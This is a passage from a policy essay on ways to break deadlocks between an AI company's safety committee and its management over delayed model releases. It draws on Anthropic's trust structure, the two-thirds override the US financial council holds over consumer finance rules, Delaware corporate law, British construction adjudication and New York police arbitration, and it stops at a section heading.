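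This answers part of the older criticism. As recently as June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and staff are the people who matter now, so outside investors who want faster releases would need their support. But the founders include the chief executive and the president, who would be on management's side in a deadlock. Amodei could not cast the founders' vote alone. Popular AI reports that a majority of the remaining founders normally decides it, and that if they cannot agree, the votes generally follow those of the public stockholders. A chief executive with the support of the other founders and most employees could probably still threaten to change the Trust.

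### Approving a release or choosing the directors

Suppose the chief executive and the officer agree to release the model on 1 March, but the trustees want the 60 days of extra work. Anthropic can still release it that day. The company has to brief the trustees regularly, so they may know about the release in advance, but management doesn't need their consent unless the case for release depends on the comparison with rivals.

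Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. A review would therefore take about five weeks, which is most of the disputed delay, and its conclusions would not be binding.

The trustees could also remove directors. They would have to agree among themselves and find replacements, and the new majority would then have to order the chief executive to withdraw the model. This might take a week with candidates ready, but the vacancies in October suggest it would take much longer. An earlier post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, criticized the Trust for not replacing two departed trustees or filling an empty board seat. The new directors would not be bound to follow the trustees'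 wishes either, since the law requires them to weigh stockholders' interests alongside the company's public purpose.

Removing directors over a 60-day delay would also be out of proportion and could start a larger fight, like the one at OpenAI in November 2023. The power suits slower problems, such as a chief executive who keeps ignoring the officer. The Trust could then change the board over several months, and a chief executive who knew this might be more careful from the start.

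A right to approve a particular release can settle a dispute within days, because the company can't release the model until the approver answers. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic require the board's approval before it releases models above a certain capability level, which they consider a relatively easy way to increase accountability. The directors would then hear the officer's objection before the release.

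The board might also split evenly. Under the charter that loops described, the chief executive breaks ties, so with six directors in office in early October, a three-to-three vote would have left the decision to Amodei.

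## Two-thirds override: the US council that can set aside consumer finance rules

A company could let its board of directors overrule the safety committee, but only with more votes than an ordinary decision needs. To win, management would have to persuade most of the directors.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sketches a rule of this kind for ethics boards, bodies that promote ethical behaviour at an AI company and might review its releases. If the ethics board is a separate legal entity, a contract can make its decisions binding. The contract could also let the company's directors override a decision "if they achieve the same voting majority as the ethics board". On the natural reading, the directors would need 60 percent of their votes to overturn a six-to-four refusal and 90 percent to overturn a nine-to-one refusal.

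The sliding bar makes sense because a split committee is weaker evidence of danger than a united one. But it also gives committee members a reason to hide their disagreements. If they all vote against a release, the directors must also be unanimous to override them, which could never happen in a company where the committee's members are also directors.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) uses the supermajority differently. In its scenario, the US government has taken over the development of the most advanced AI. Before each new stage, such as using a new model internally, the technical teams would have to convince a supermajority of an expert board that it was safe. A simple majority would be enough for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as approving a new testing method. The paper doesn't specify the share, but under a two-thirds rule any four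 members of a nine-member board could block the next stage. A cautious minority of the deciding board would therefore hold the veto, and there would be no separate committee to overrule.

### The Council's power over the Bureau

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the 2008 financial crisis, lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council set aside a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule by a two-thirds vote. The Bureau's rules protect people who borrow, save and make payments. The Council consists of the heads of the main financial regulators and is led by the Treasury Secretary. According to the fact sheet *Accountability Measures Unique to the CFPB*, no other agency's rules can be overridden by fellow regulators.

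The arrangement resembles a safety committee under a board of directors. The Bureau protects one group, consumers, while the Council is responsible for the stability of the whole financial system. The Bureau's director also has one of the Council's ten votes, much as a committee member may sit on the board.

Under section 5513 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, any agency on the Council has 10 days after the Bureau publishes a final rule to petition against it, provided that the agency has already tried in good faith to settle its concerns with the Bureau. Setting the rule aside takes two thirds of the members then serving, or seven votes when all ten are in office, so abstaining has the same effect as voting to keep the rule. The Council has 45 days from the petition to decide, or up to 90 days if the rule is suspended while the Council considers it. If the Council hasn't set the rule aside by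 then, the petition lapses and the rule stands.

The provisions on stays are hard to reconcile. One paragraph lets the Treasury Secretary, as chair, grant a stay when any member agency asks for one, but a later paragraph allows a stay only by the same two-thirds vote. The Council could have cleared this up in the procedural rules that the statute tells it to write. But the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) reports that every rule the Council has issued since 2010 concerns either its power to designate important institutions or its handling of freedom-of-information requests. An AI company that copied this drafting would have a serious problem, because a chair who could suspend the committee's refusal without a vote would not need an override in a dispute over a 60-day delay.

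Council members may vote to set a rule aside only if it would put the safety and soundness of the banking system, or the stability of the financial system, at risk. Thinking a rule is bad for consumers or unfair to banks is not enough. Before a member votes to set a rule aside, the member's agency must consider the information from both sides and officially determine, at a public meeting where applicable, that the rule poses such a risk. The Council must publish its reasons, and the courts can review a decision to set a rule aside.

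Under this standard of review, the Council's members don't have to redo the Bureau's work on consumers, because they consider a different harm, which they know more about. This feature would also suit a board of directors. An AI company could let directors override a refusal only if the delay itself would cause a specified serious harm, such as leaving hospitals without a tool they rely on. The directors would not have to judge whether a pathogen filter needs 30 or 60 more days of work, but they also couldn't correct a committee that had misread the test results.

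### The arbitration rule of 2017

Many American banks and card companies put clauses in their contracts that send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. On 10 July 2017 the Bureau issued a rule to stop companies from using these clauses to block group lawsuits. The same day, Keith Noreika, acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote to the Bureau's director, Richard Cordray, raising concerns about bank safety. Insurance Journal's *Consumer Protection Bureau Vows to Defend Mandatory Arbitration Ban* (2017) reported that the letter cleared the way to use an "untested" power.

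Cordray replied two days later that there was no basis for claiming that the rule put the banking system at risk. He added that the OCC had not mentioned such concerns at meetings in 2015, 2016 or 2017, and had told the Bureau on 26 June that it had no comments on the draft. His complaint was also a legal argument, because an agency may petition only if it has tried in good faith to resolve its concerns.

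On 17 July Noreika asked Cordray to delay publication until OCC staff had analysed the Bureau's data. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Acting Comptroller Asks Director Cordray to Delay Publication of CFPB Final Arbitration* (2017) linked the request to the 10-day limit, which starts only when a rule appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Bureau published the rule two days later. On 31 July OCC (2017) released a statement in which Noreika said he would not petition because his staff could not finish their review in the time allowed and Congress was already considering repeal.

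The Bureau thus chose when the period for challenging its own rule began, which also affected who would vote. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *The Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2017), lawyers counted five Democratic appointees among the ten voting members, so opponents of the rule needed two of those seats to change hands to win on Republican votes alone. One term ended in September and another on 29 November. The lawyers thought a Republican supermajority would have been theoretically possible if the Bureau had waited until late August to publish. Because it published on 19 July, the council would have had to decide by late October, before the second term ended, even with a petition on the last day and a full 90-day stay.

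The rule's opponents would also have struggled with the legal test. The Bureau estimated that about 53,000 companies would spend between $2.62 billion and $5.23 billion over five years defending extra lawsuits. Even the higher figure averages less than $100,000 per company. The Bureau also argued that most banks had no arbitration clauses and were sound without them. The lawyers at Consumer Finance Monitor were unpersuaded because most banks are small and rarely face group lawsuits, while 45.6 percent of the 103 largest banks the Bureau had studied used the clauses. Their criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the costs would endanger the banking system.

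Congress repealed the rule instead. The House voted 231 to 190 in late July (Quarles, *Senate Votes 51-50 to Kill the CFPB’s Anti-Arbitration Rule*). The Senate split 50 to 50 on 24 October. Vice President Mike Pence broke the tie (Freking, 2017, *Senate GOP votes to repeal consumer rule*). The president signed the repeal on 1 November.

### Why nobody has used the power

As of November 2025, the Council had never voted on a Bureau rule, stayed one or set one aside, according to the Congressional Research Service. One explanation is that the Bureau avoids writing dangerous rules because it expects the Council to reject them, so the power works without the Council using it. The other is that opponents of a rule have easier ways to get rid of it.

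Deterrence is hard to test because a rule that the Bureau never proposed leaves little evidence. The Bureau did respond to safety concerns in the text of its arbitration rule, as a regulator wary of the Council would, but it would probably have answered such comments anyway. When Noreika raised the possibility of a petition, the Bureau still published the rule. It had little to fear, since any four members can block an override when all ten are in office.

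The evidence for easier alternatives is better. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can repeal a rule with a simple majority in each house and the president's signature. It repealed a Bureau rule this way in 2017 and two more in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Repeals of CFPB Overdraft, Digital Payment Rules* (2025). One of the 2025 rules capped overdraft fees at $5, and the other put digital payment companies under the Bureau's supervision. The Supreme Court held in *Seila Law v. CFPB* that the president may dismiss the Bureau's director at will, so a president who dislikes the Bureau's rules can appoint a director who will write different ones.

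These routes are easy only for a side that already holds the presidency. When President Biden vetoed the repeal of a Bureau rule on small-business lending, senators voted 54 to 45 in favor of overriding the veto, according to Ballotpedia. This fell short of the two thirds that the Constitution requires, so the rule survived.

A two-thirds vote on the Council is possible. The Council has used the same share, with the added condition that the Treasury Secretary agree, to designate four large financial companies for stricter supervision and later to release three of them, and some of those votes were not unanimous. The narrow legal test and the 10-day deadline are probably bigger obstacles to an override. Critics in Congress wanted the Council to have more power, and in 2014 the House passed the *Consumer Financial Freedom and Washington Accountability Act*, which would have strengthened the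 Council's review of Bureau rules. The statute still requires a two-thirds vote.

If an AI company adopted a two-thirds override, it might go unused because management found it simpler to replace the committee's members. Lack of use would therefore not be good evidence that the directors and the committee agreed.

### Counting votes on a company board

Whether a supermajority rule protects a committee depends mostly on how many seats the committee has. On a board of 11 directors, a two-thirds rule needs eight votes. If four directors sit on the safety committee, management would have to win over all seven others and at least one committee member. A united committee could therefore block every override, which would in effect give it the same absolute veto as a research ethics board. These are the latest public numbers for OpenAI's nonprofit board and its committee, though OpenAI has not published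 any such rule.

On a nine-member board with three directors on the committee, the other six can reach the two-thirds needed for an override, but only if they all agree. If each of the six favours the override with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all six do is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. A simple majority needs only five votes, and the chance that at least five of the six agree is 0.9⁶ + 6 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1, or 89 percent.

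A united committee can block a two-thirds override if it holds more than a third of the board's seats, so adding a single director can remove its guaranteed veto. If the 11-member board appoints a twelfth director who isn't on the four-member committee, an override still takes eight votes, but there are now eight directors outside the committee.

The rule must also specify who may vote. Committee members have already judged the case, and the chief executive is a party to the dispute, so a company might exclude either or both. The table shows the results for the nine-member board, assuming that all committee members vote against an override, the chief executive is one of the other six members, and the threshold is a share of those allowed to vote.

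| Who may vote | Two-thirds rule | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| All nine directors | 6 votes, 53% | 5 votes, 89% |
| Everyone except the chief executive | 6 votes, impossible | 5 votes, 59% |
| Everyone except the committee | 4 votes, 98% | 4 votes, 98% |
| Neither the chief executive nor the committee | 4 votes, 92% | 3 votes, 99% |

Excluding the committee from the vote removes nearly all of its protection. With six voters, two thirds and a simple majority are both four votes, so the two-thirds rule adds nothing. Excluding only the chief executive gives the committee a complete veto. If the rule instead requires two thirds of all directors in office, as the Council's rule does for its serving members, excluding the committee changes nothing, because management still needs all six other directors.

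The percentages assume that the directors decide independently, which is unrealistic because they read the same test report, hear the same presentation from the chief executive and talk to each other before voting. Suppose instead that half of all disputes are clear-cut and all six favour the override, while in the other half each independently favours it with probability 0.8. Each director still favours an override 90 percent of the time, but it now passes in 63 percent of disputes under the two-thirds rule and 83 percent under a simple majority. If the six always vote together, it passes 90 percent of the time under either rule.

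A supermajority therefore protects a small committee most when at least one of the other directors is hard to persuade, and much less when they think alike. Suppose one of the six is as likely to vote no as yes, while the other five each still have a 0.9 chance of voting yes. If they vote independently, an override succeeds only 30 percent of the time under a two-thirds rule, compared with 75 percent under a simple majority. Appointing one sceptical outsider to the board could protect the committee more than raising the threshold.

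### Dissolving the committee instead of outvoting it

Managers who lack the votes for an override would look for an easier route, as the arbitration rule's opponents did in 2017. Corporate law may provide one. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations, so the state's General Corporation Law governs what their boards can do. Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute* explains that under section 141(a), the board manages the company's business and affairs or directs those who do, with some exceptions. A company can create an exception in its charter, the founding document it files with the state.

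Section 141(c) lets the board set up committees of one or more directors and give them most of its own powers. If the board created a committee by resolution, it can ordinarily pass another resolution to dissolve the committee, replace its members or narrow its powers. A resolution usually requires a simple majority of the directors at a meeting.

On the nine-member board, five directors could therefore abolish the committee, though overruling it would take six. If only the usual minimum of five directors attended the meeting, three votes would be enough to abolish it. Putting the two-thirds rule in the resolution that creates the committee doesn't help much, because a simple majority can repeal the rule and approve the release on the same day. Schuett and colleagues see the same weakness in ethics boards inside a company, which the directors or senior managers can disband at their discretion.

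The charter offers better protection. Delaware allows a charter to require a larger vote of the directors for particular decisions, and changing the charter normally takes a vote of the stockholders as well as the board. Bylaws, the company's internal rules, can also require a larger vote, but many charters let the board amend the bylaws alone. The charter would have to cover every way around the override, including dissolving the committee, changing its members, cutting its powers and adding seats to the board. Schuett and colleagues suggest that removing an ethics board member should require a special majority and a special reason, and that members should not be removable for their substantive decisions.

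Stockholders with enough votes could still change an arrangement set by a charter clause, much as a stockholder supermajority can change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A statute would be harder for the company to escape. The Council can set aside the Bureau's rules, but it can't abolish the Bureau or replace its director, because Congress set up both bodies by law. For similar reasons, Hastings-Woodhouse wants an act of Congress to give the government project's board its authority.

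### Giving the final decision to outsiders

A company might instead want non-directors, such as biosecurity experts or an arbitrator, to make the final decision. It can't put them on a committee with the board's powers, because section 141(c) reserves those committees for directors. A contract that gives outsiders a binding say could conflict with section 141(a), since it takes a decision away from the board. Delaware's courts have spent several years on a similar conflict at Moelis & Company, an investment bank.

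In 2014 the bank signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis. According to Quimbee's *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co*, a case brief, the board needed his approval before taking almost any action. He could also control the membership of its committees and in effect choose a majority of the directors. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023. The next year the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, ruled that various provisions of the agreement violated section 141(a) and were void.

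The legislature responded in 2024 by adding section 122(18), which confirms that a board can give stockholders governance rights by contract, as Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* explains. Such a contract can require the company to get approval from a particular person or body before it acts.

On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Chancery ruling. It held that the provisions were at most voidable, meaning they stand unless someone successfully challenges them in time. According to Reed Smith's *Moelis Reversed*, the court reasoned that the company could have achieved the same aims lawfully, for example by amending its charter. The pension fund had three years from the 2014 agreement to sue, and it missed that deadline. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reins In Moelis on Procedure, Not Policy*, the court left open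 whether the agreement had broken section 141(a).

For an AI company, writing the outsiders' power into the charter is still the safest option. Section 122(18) also allows the company to grant that power by contract with a current or future stockholder. OpenAI agreed to sign a contract giving the nonprofit's safety committee a right of approval, and that contract seems to qualify because the nonprofit holds shares in the company. Section 122(18) would not cover a contract only with an arbitrator or a panel of experts who own no stock, and the validity of such a contract could depend on the question the Supreme Court left open.

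Anyone who wanted to challenge the wording of such a contract would probably have to sue within about three years. A company that releases several models a year might well have its first deadlock in that period, and a stockholder who wanted the model released could ask a court to strike down the outsiders' power during the dispute.

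## Binding decisions in 28 days: adjudication in British construction

Since 1998, either party to most British construction contracts has had the right to take a dispute to an adjudicator, an independent outsider who normally has 28 days to decide it. The loser must comply at once, but can still ask a court or an arbitrator to decide the dispute afresh. A similar procedure could break deadlocks between a safety committee and management. But this procedure relies on being able to undo a wrong decision later, which is not possible for every kind of release.

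### Why Parliament wanted quick decisions

Builders and their customers often argue about money, because plans change and work runs late. A firm that has done the work usually can't wait long for a decision, because it has wages and suppliers to pay. If the money doesn't come, it may stop work or go bankrupt, which holds up everyone else on the site.

In the early 1990s the only compulsory ways to settle such disputes were the courts and arbitration. Both were slow and expensive, and many builders were small firms. The judge John Newey wrote that involvement in either was "at best a misfortune and at worst a catastrophe even for the successful parties" (quoted in Nazzini and Kalisz, *2022 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom*, 2022).

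After a recession and a run of insolvencies, Sir Michael Latham reviewed the industry in 1994 and recommended adjudication in all the standard contracts, backed by legislation, with the loser required to comply immediately. Some standard subcontracts had already used adjudicators since the 1970s to decide who should be paid until an arbitrator settled the dispute, according to i-law's textbook *Adjudication in Construction Law*. Parliament created a right to adjudication in the Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996, and the right took effect on 1 May 1998.

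### From notice to decision

Section 108 of the Act, reproduced in *Right to refer disputes to adjudication* (2006), lists what a construction contract must contain. If a contract does not meet these requirements, the default procedure in the *Scheme for Construction Contracts (England and Wales) Regulations 1998* applies instead.

Suppose a subcontractor believes the main contractor owes it £200,000. It may give notice of adjudication at any time, and does so on 1 March. The contract must set a timetable aimed at appointing an adjudicator and referring the dispute to them within seven days, by 8 March. The main contractor then typically gets 7 to 14 days to respond. The adjudicator must decide within 28 days of the referral, by 5 April, or by 19 April if the subcontractor agrees to the maximum 14-day extension. Any longer extension needs the consent of both sides.

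If the adjudicator orders payment, the main contractor must pay even if it is sure the decision is wrong. The decision is binding until a court or arbitrator finally decides the dispute or the two sides reach their own agreement.

### Enforcing a decision that may be wrong

The first court test concerned a shopping centre in Carmarthen, Wales. The main contractor, Morrison, and its groundworks subcontractor, Macob, disagreed about a regular payment for completed work, the trade magazine Building reported. An adjudicator ruled for Macob. According to the law firm Fenwick Elliott's *Macob Civil Engineering v Morrison Construction Limited*, Morrison argued that the adjudicator had breached natural justice, the basic rules of a fair hearing, and that an arbitrator had to decide the dispute before a court could enforce the decision.

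On 12 February 1999 Mr Justice Dyson enforced the adjudicator's decision anyway. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Nazzini and Kalisz, that Parliament had plainly meant to create "a speedy mechanism for settling disputes" on a provisional basis. He also found Morrison's position contradictory, because a company could not ask an arbitrator to review the decision and also argue that there was no enforceable decision, as the law firm CMS explains in *Macob Civil Engineering Ltd v Morrison Construction Ltd*. The winner could enforce the decision through summary judgment, a quick court procedure without a full trial.

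Bouygues v Dahl-Jensen was a harder case because the adjudicator had made a clear mistake. Customers commonly hold back a small share of each payment, called retention, until the work is finished. The adjudicator counted retention that was not yet due, and so ordered Bouygues to pay Dahl-Jensen when Dahl-Jensen owed Bouygues money. Dyson enforced the decision in November 1999, and *Adjudication update 1* (Rawstron, 2000) called his judgment the most important of recent months. The Court of Appeal agreed with Dyson in 2000 because the adjudicator had answered the question the parties put to him, which made his decision binding even though the answer was wrong.

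But the Court of Appeal also suspended the payment, because Dahl-Jensen was in liquidation and Bouygues might never have recovered its money. The courts still take this precaution, since "pay now, argue later" is acceptable only if the payer could get the money back. Nazzini and Godhe (2024) explain in *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom* that an insolvent company must provide clear security to enforce a decision against someone with a claim of their own.

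A losing party can still resist enforcement if the adjudicator had no power to decide the dispute or seriously breached natural justice. These limits took a lot of litigation to establish. Gould (2003) counted at least 170 reported cases in the first five years, most of them about adjudication. A company that invented its own procedure for model releases would start without such case law, so its first deadlocks might turn into arguments about the procedure.

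### Who uses adjudication and how long it takes

King's College London and the Adjudication Society, a non-profit body that promotes the procedure, surveyed the organisations that nominate adjudicators and 166 people involved in cases. Nazzini and Godhe report 2,264 referrals between May 2023 and April 2024, the most on record and 9 percent more than the year before. There were 187 in the first year and 1,064 in 2010–11. The growth might mean that firms trust the procedure, or that easy access to a decision-maker makes them more likely to pursue disputes. Researchers have studied the second effect mainly in labour arbitration.

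Adjudications usually take longer than 28 days. Only 16 percent of survey respondents said that cases typically finished within the limit, while 48 percent said 29 to 42 days and 32 percent said 43 to 75 days. These periods run from the referral, so the wait from the notice of adjudication can be a week longer. Respondents most often attributed the length to the complexity of the case. Adjudicators nevertheless spend only about 34 to 47 hours on a typical case, by the survey's estimate.

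Most adjudicators are not practising lawyers. Quantity surveyors, who measure and price building work, were the largest group among the 44 who answered the 2022 survey, with 32 percent of the answers. Claims consultants made up 14 percent, engineers 10 percent, architects and solicitors in private practice 8 percent each, and barristers 3 percent. Adjudicators therefore often know the subject before a case begins, which helps explain how they can decide a dispute over several hundred thousand pounds in about a week's work.

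Few losing parties seem to take the dispute further. In the 2024 survey, 52 percent of respondents had seen no adjudicated dispute go on to court or arbitration in the past year, and another 18 percent put the share below 5 percent. About half of respondents had been involved in five or fewer cases that year, so these figures are impressions rather than a count of disputes.

When a party refuses to comply, the court usually enforces the adjudicator's decision. Nazzini and Godhe found 219 published enforcement judgments since October 2011, in which the courts enforced 77 percent of decisions in full and 3 percent in part, and refused to enforce 20 percent. Most cases settle before judgment, so the decisions that reach judgment are probably the more doubtful ones, and the success rate for all adjudicators' decisions is likely to be higher.

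### Ambush, cost and rough justice

The party that starts an adjudication can spend months preparing, while the other side may have about three weeks from the notice to answer many documents. In the 2022 survey, 59 percent of respondents said parties sometimes abused the procedure for strategic advantage, and 22 percent said this happened always or most of the time. Some firms reportedly start cases just before Christmas.

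Nazzini and Kalisz reply that adjudicators can protect the other side by declining a case they cannot decide fairly in the time allowed, or by excluding late evidence. In 2003, a court held that one adjudicator had breached natural justice by admitting such evidence. Christmas ambushes also appear to be uncommon, since nominating bodies received 124 referrals in December 2023, compared with a monthly average of 189 that year.

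A related complaint concerns "smash and grab" claims, the most common type of claim in 2024. If a customer misses the deadline for disputing a bill, it owes the full amount, whatever the work was worth, and must pay before it can start an adjudication about the true value. Supporters can point out that the rule keeps cash moving, as Parliament intended, but it also lets a party win without anyone examining the merits. The same problem would arise, with higher stakes, if a company made a safety objection lapse whenever the committee filed its reasons late.

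Cost is a barrier for small builders but would matter less to an AI company. Adjudicators' fees typically came to £12,000 to £14,000 in both surveys. The parties' own lawyers and experts can cost far more, and the winner normally has to bear those costs itself because an adjudicator can make the loser pay only the adjudicator's fees. Nominating bodies have responded with simpler procedures, which now handle almost a fifth of referrals at the bodies that offer them. Under one, for claims below £20,000, the decision is due within 14 days and the cost is capped at £1,000.

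The complaint about rough justice is harder to answer, because only 15 percent of respondents in 2022 said they had never seen a clear error that changed the outcome. Another 38 percent thought such errors occurred in up to 10 percent of decisions, and 27 percent thought they occurred in 11 to 30 percent. One quantity surveyor said the outcome had become "a coin toss". An in-house lawyer complained that adjudicators in technical professional negligence disputes received more information than they could examine and made bad or "middle of the road" decisions.

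Defenders answer that these are perceptions, that judges and arbitrators make mistakes too, and that a court can correct the result later. The low number of later court cases partly supports them, but it could also mean that the losers can't afford to continue, or that after paying they prefer to forget the matter. Latham wanted quick decisions, which meant accepting some inaccuracy.

In the same survey, 40 percent of respondents who were not mainly adjudicators had also at least once suspected an adjudicator of bias, most often because of a relationship with a party or its representatives. But courts have rarely found actual bias, and 78 percent of respondents thought adjudicators treated the parties equally always or most of the time. Distrust could well be a worse problem in AI safety, where the people able to judge a model's safeguards have often worked for the companies that build such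 models.

### Why "binding for now" does not suit published weights

If an adjudicator wrongly orders Bouygues to pay, Bouygues loses the use of its money for a while, and a court can later order repayment. Quick decisions that are sometimes wrong are acceptable because a mistake does limited harm. In a dispute over a model release, whether the harm is limited depends on what the adjudicator orders and how the company releases the model.

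| The adjudicator orders the company to | If that was wrong, a later decision can | It cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the model | Allow the release | Give back the lost days |
| Release it to a few vetted customers | Withdraw access | Take back what those customers learned |
| Release it to the public on the company's own servers | Withdraw access | Undo harm that users did meanwhile |
| Publish the weights | Do almost nothing | Recover the copies |

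An interim order to hold a release is the closest equivalent to an adjudicator's order to pay. Management cannot recover the cost of the delay from the committee, which is part of the same company, but that cost stops growing when the hold ends. A company cannot recall published weights, so an interim order to publish them is effectively final.

We can quantify the difference using the disputed 60-day delay. Suppose management gives notice on 1 March and the company holds the model until the adjudicator decides on day 35. An order to release would then let the company release the model 25 days earlier. Let *p* be the probability that the extra safeguards are needed. For simplicity, assume that each day without the safeguards does as much harm if they are needed as each day of earlier release does good if they are not.

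For a model on the company's own servers, the expected gain from release is 25 × (1 − *p*) and the expected loss is 25 × *p*, because the safeguards will be ready on day 60. Release is better if *p* is below 50 percent. If the company publishes the weights and people use them for three years, the expected gain is the same but the expected loss is 1,095 × *p*, so *p* must be below 25 ÷ 1,120, or 2.2 percent, for release to be better. If people use the weights for only one year, the threshold is 6.4 percent.

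The calculation assumes that the 60 days of work would have built some protection into the weights, since filters on the company's servers do not protect copies run elsewhere. It also treats every day's harm as equal, although people may move to newer models. Even so, a decision-maker who has spent a week on the case will rarely be 98 percent sure, particularly if the survey respondents are roughly right about how often adjudicators make serious mistakes.

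Management could fairly object that an adjudicator who can never order publication is of limited use to a company whose business is open models. Such a company could still use adjudication to get permission to offer the model to vetted customers on its own servers while a final decision-maker with more time decides whether to publish the weights. The adjudicator could also rule that a hold should last only 30 days, but the company would still need the final decision-maker's agreement to publish after that.

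### Who would appoint the adjudicator, and with what powers

British parties can name an adjudicator in their contract or leave the choice to a nominating body, usually a professional organisation with a list of trained adjudicators. If the contract names neither, the party that starts the case may pick the nominating body. One such body, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, received 59 percent of the referrals in the 2024 survey. An adjudicator nominated under the default procedure has two days to accept or decline.

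An AI company should not let whichever side starts the dispute choose the adjudicator, because management and the committee would each know which experts were likely to agree with them. The two sides could instead agree on a list of perhaps six experts before any dispute arose and use them in turn, as the barristers' association TECBAR generally does with its adjudicators. The experts would need to sign confidentiality agreements and get access to the company's systems in advance, or paperwork would use up the 28 days. A testing firm that already works for the company would be able to start sooner, but it might not want to upset a customer.

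The adjudicator's powers would have to follow from what a later decision could reverse. For a model on the company's servers, they could include ordering:

- a hold until a fixed date, or until the filters pass a named test
- a shorter delay than the committee wanted
- release to vetted customers, with monitoring and a right to withdraw access
- full release on the company's servers, if the adjudicator is confident that the remaining risk is small

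For open weights, the adjudicator should be able to order only a hold or limited access without publication. British adjudicators are used to deciding how many days someone may have. In the 2022 survey, 73 percent of respondents named claims for extra time to finish a building among the most common types of claim.

The hold on the release would have to start automatically when either side gave notice, and it would need an end date. Few parties who lose a British adjudication go on to court, so the provisional decision usually stands. An open-ended "interim" hold could likewise become a permanent ban that nobody had properly considered.

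Even then, 35 days is a long time in a dispute over 60 days. With a 14-day extension, the decision comes on day 49, leaving at most 11 days to save. The company could use a shorter timetable. In Singapore, where adjudicators decide only payment disputes, the law envisages a decision in seven days, according to Nazzini and Kalisz. Seven days might be enough to check whether the pathogen filters withstand a specified set of attacks, but probably not to judge every danger of a new model, so the parties would need to agree on a narrow question first.

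A right to adjudicate is also worth little if the loser can ignore the result. Management would gladly carry out an order to release a model, but if the adjudicator ordered a hold and the chief executive shipped anyway, somebody would have to go to court. A committee inside the company may have no standing to sue, unlike OpenAI's nonprofit, which has a separate contract. The 1996 Act covers only construction contracts, so the right to adjudicate would have to come from the company's charter or a contract, assuming the law lets the company give an outsider the decision. British builders can also rely on a specialist court that has enforced adjudicators' decisions for more than 25 years, whereas a judge would be enforcing one at an AI company for the first time.

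## Arbitration of police and firefighter contracts in New York

Since 1974, arbitrators in New York have set the terms of new contracts for police officers and firefighters. This is called interest arbitration, and it differs from British adjudication, which usually decides what an existing contract requires. Disputes over model releases often raise the same kind of open question, because no existing document settles whether, for example, leaky pathogen filters need 30 more days of work or 60. Researchers have also used the New York cases to study whether people stop trying to agree once an outsider can decide for them, which is a risk for any company that adopts a rule for breaking deadlocks.

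### From a strike ban to a binding award

New York's Taylor Law of 1967 lets public employees bargain over pay and conditions but forbids them to strike. Its drafters advised against compulsory arbitration because the parties would be tempted "simply to disagree and let the arbitrator decide", according to a passage quoted by the Empire Center, a think tank critical of the law. The law relied instead on mediation and on fact-finding, in which a neutral third party investigates and recommends a settlement that neither side has to accept. *The Long-Haul Effects of Interest Arbitration* (Kochan, Lipsky and colleagues, 2009) counts nearly forty public-sector strikes in the two years after the law passed. In 1974 the legislature made arbitration compulsory for police and firefighters outside New York City as a three-year experiment. It has kept the procedure since and later extended it to the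 city.

The New York State Senate's *Resolution of disputes in the course of collective negotiations* sets out the current stages. If talks stall, either side can ask the state's Public Employment Relations Board for help, and the board appoints a mediator. After 15 days without a settlement, either side may petition for arbitration. The employer and the union each appoint one member of a three-person panel and try to agree on a neutral chair. If they can't, the board sends them a list of names, they take turns striking names, and the last person left becomes chair. The panel hears evidence and decides by majority vote. Its award binds both sides, usually for no more than two years, and the local legislature cannot reject it.

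The 1974 version of the law put fact-finding between mediation and arbitration. Anderson, MacDonald and O'Reilly (1977), in *Impasse Resolution in Public Sector Collective Bargaining*, report that in 70 percent of the cases studied, the panel awarded the pay the fact-finder had recommended. The legislature has since dropped fact-finding for police and firefighters.

The panel must make a "just and reasonable" decision, taking into account what comparable employees earn, the public's interest, the employer's ability to pay and the terms of past contracts. Courts reviewing an award ask only whether it has a plausible basis. When Nassau County challenged an 8.5 percent raise for its police, a judge sent the case back to the panel, which held 25 more days of hearings and awarded 9.5 percent. The state's highest court upheld the new figure.

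The neutral chair needs one more vote for a majority, so the other two members keep bargaining in private after the hearings end. In the first three years, 60 percent of awards were unanimous. Nearly all of the ten experienced arbitrators whom Kochan and colleagues interviewed preferred this three-member panel to a single arbitrator. An AI company could copy the panel by seating a safety committee member and an executive with a neutral chair. Both would know the test results, and they could warn the chair against an order that the engineers couldn't carry out.

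New York City's largest police union entered the procedure in July 2026, when the board appointed two mediators. Its officers had worked without a new contract for almost a year (DeStefano, 2026, *PBA contract talks with NYC at impasse, state labor board finds*). The union's previous contract dispute with the city reached arbitration, but the two sides settled just before the ruling.

Arbitration has achieved its main purpose of preventing strikes. Police and firefighters held no full strikes in the three decades that Kochan and colleagues studied, although some units called in sick or refused overtime. Teachers, who do not have compulsory arbitration, went on strike 33 times between 1977 and 2007. *The Impact of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Disputes*, which uses a large national sample of state and local contracts, reports that strikes caused the most lost working days where the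 law provided no explicit framework for disputes. This is a reason for AI companies to write down some procedure for resolving deadlocks, even an imperfect one.

### Does arbitration discourage agreement?

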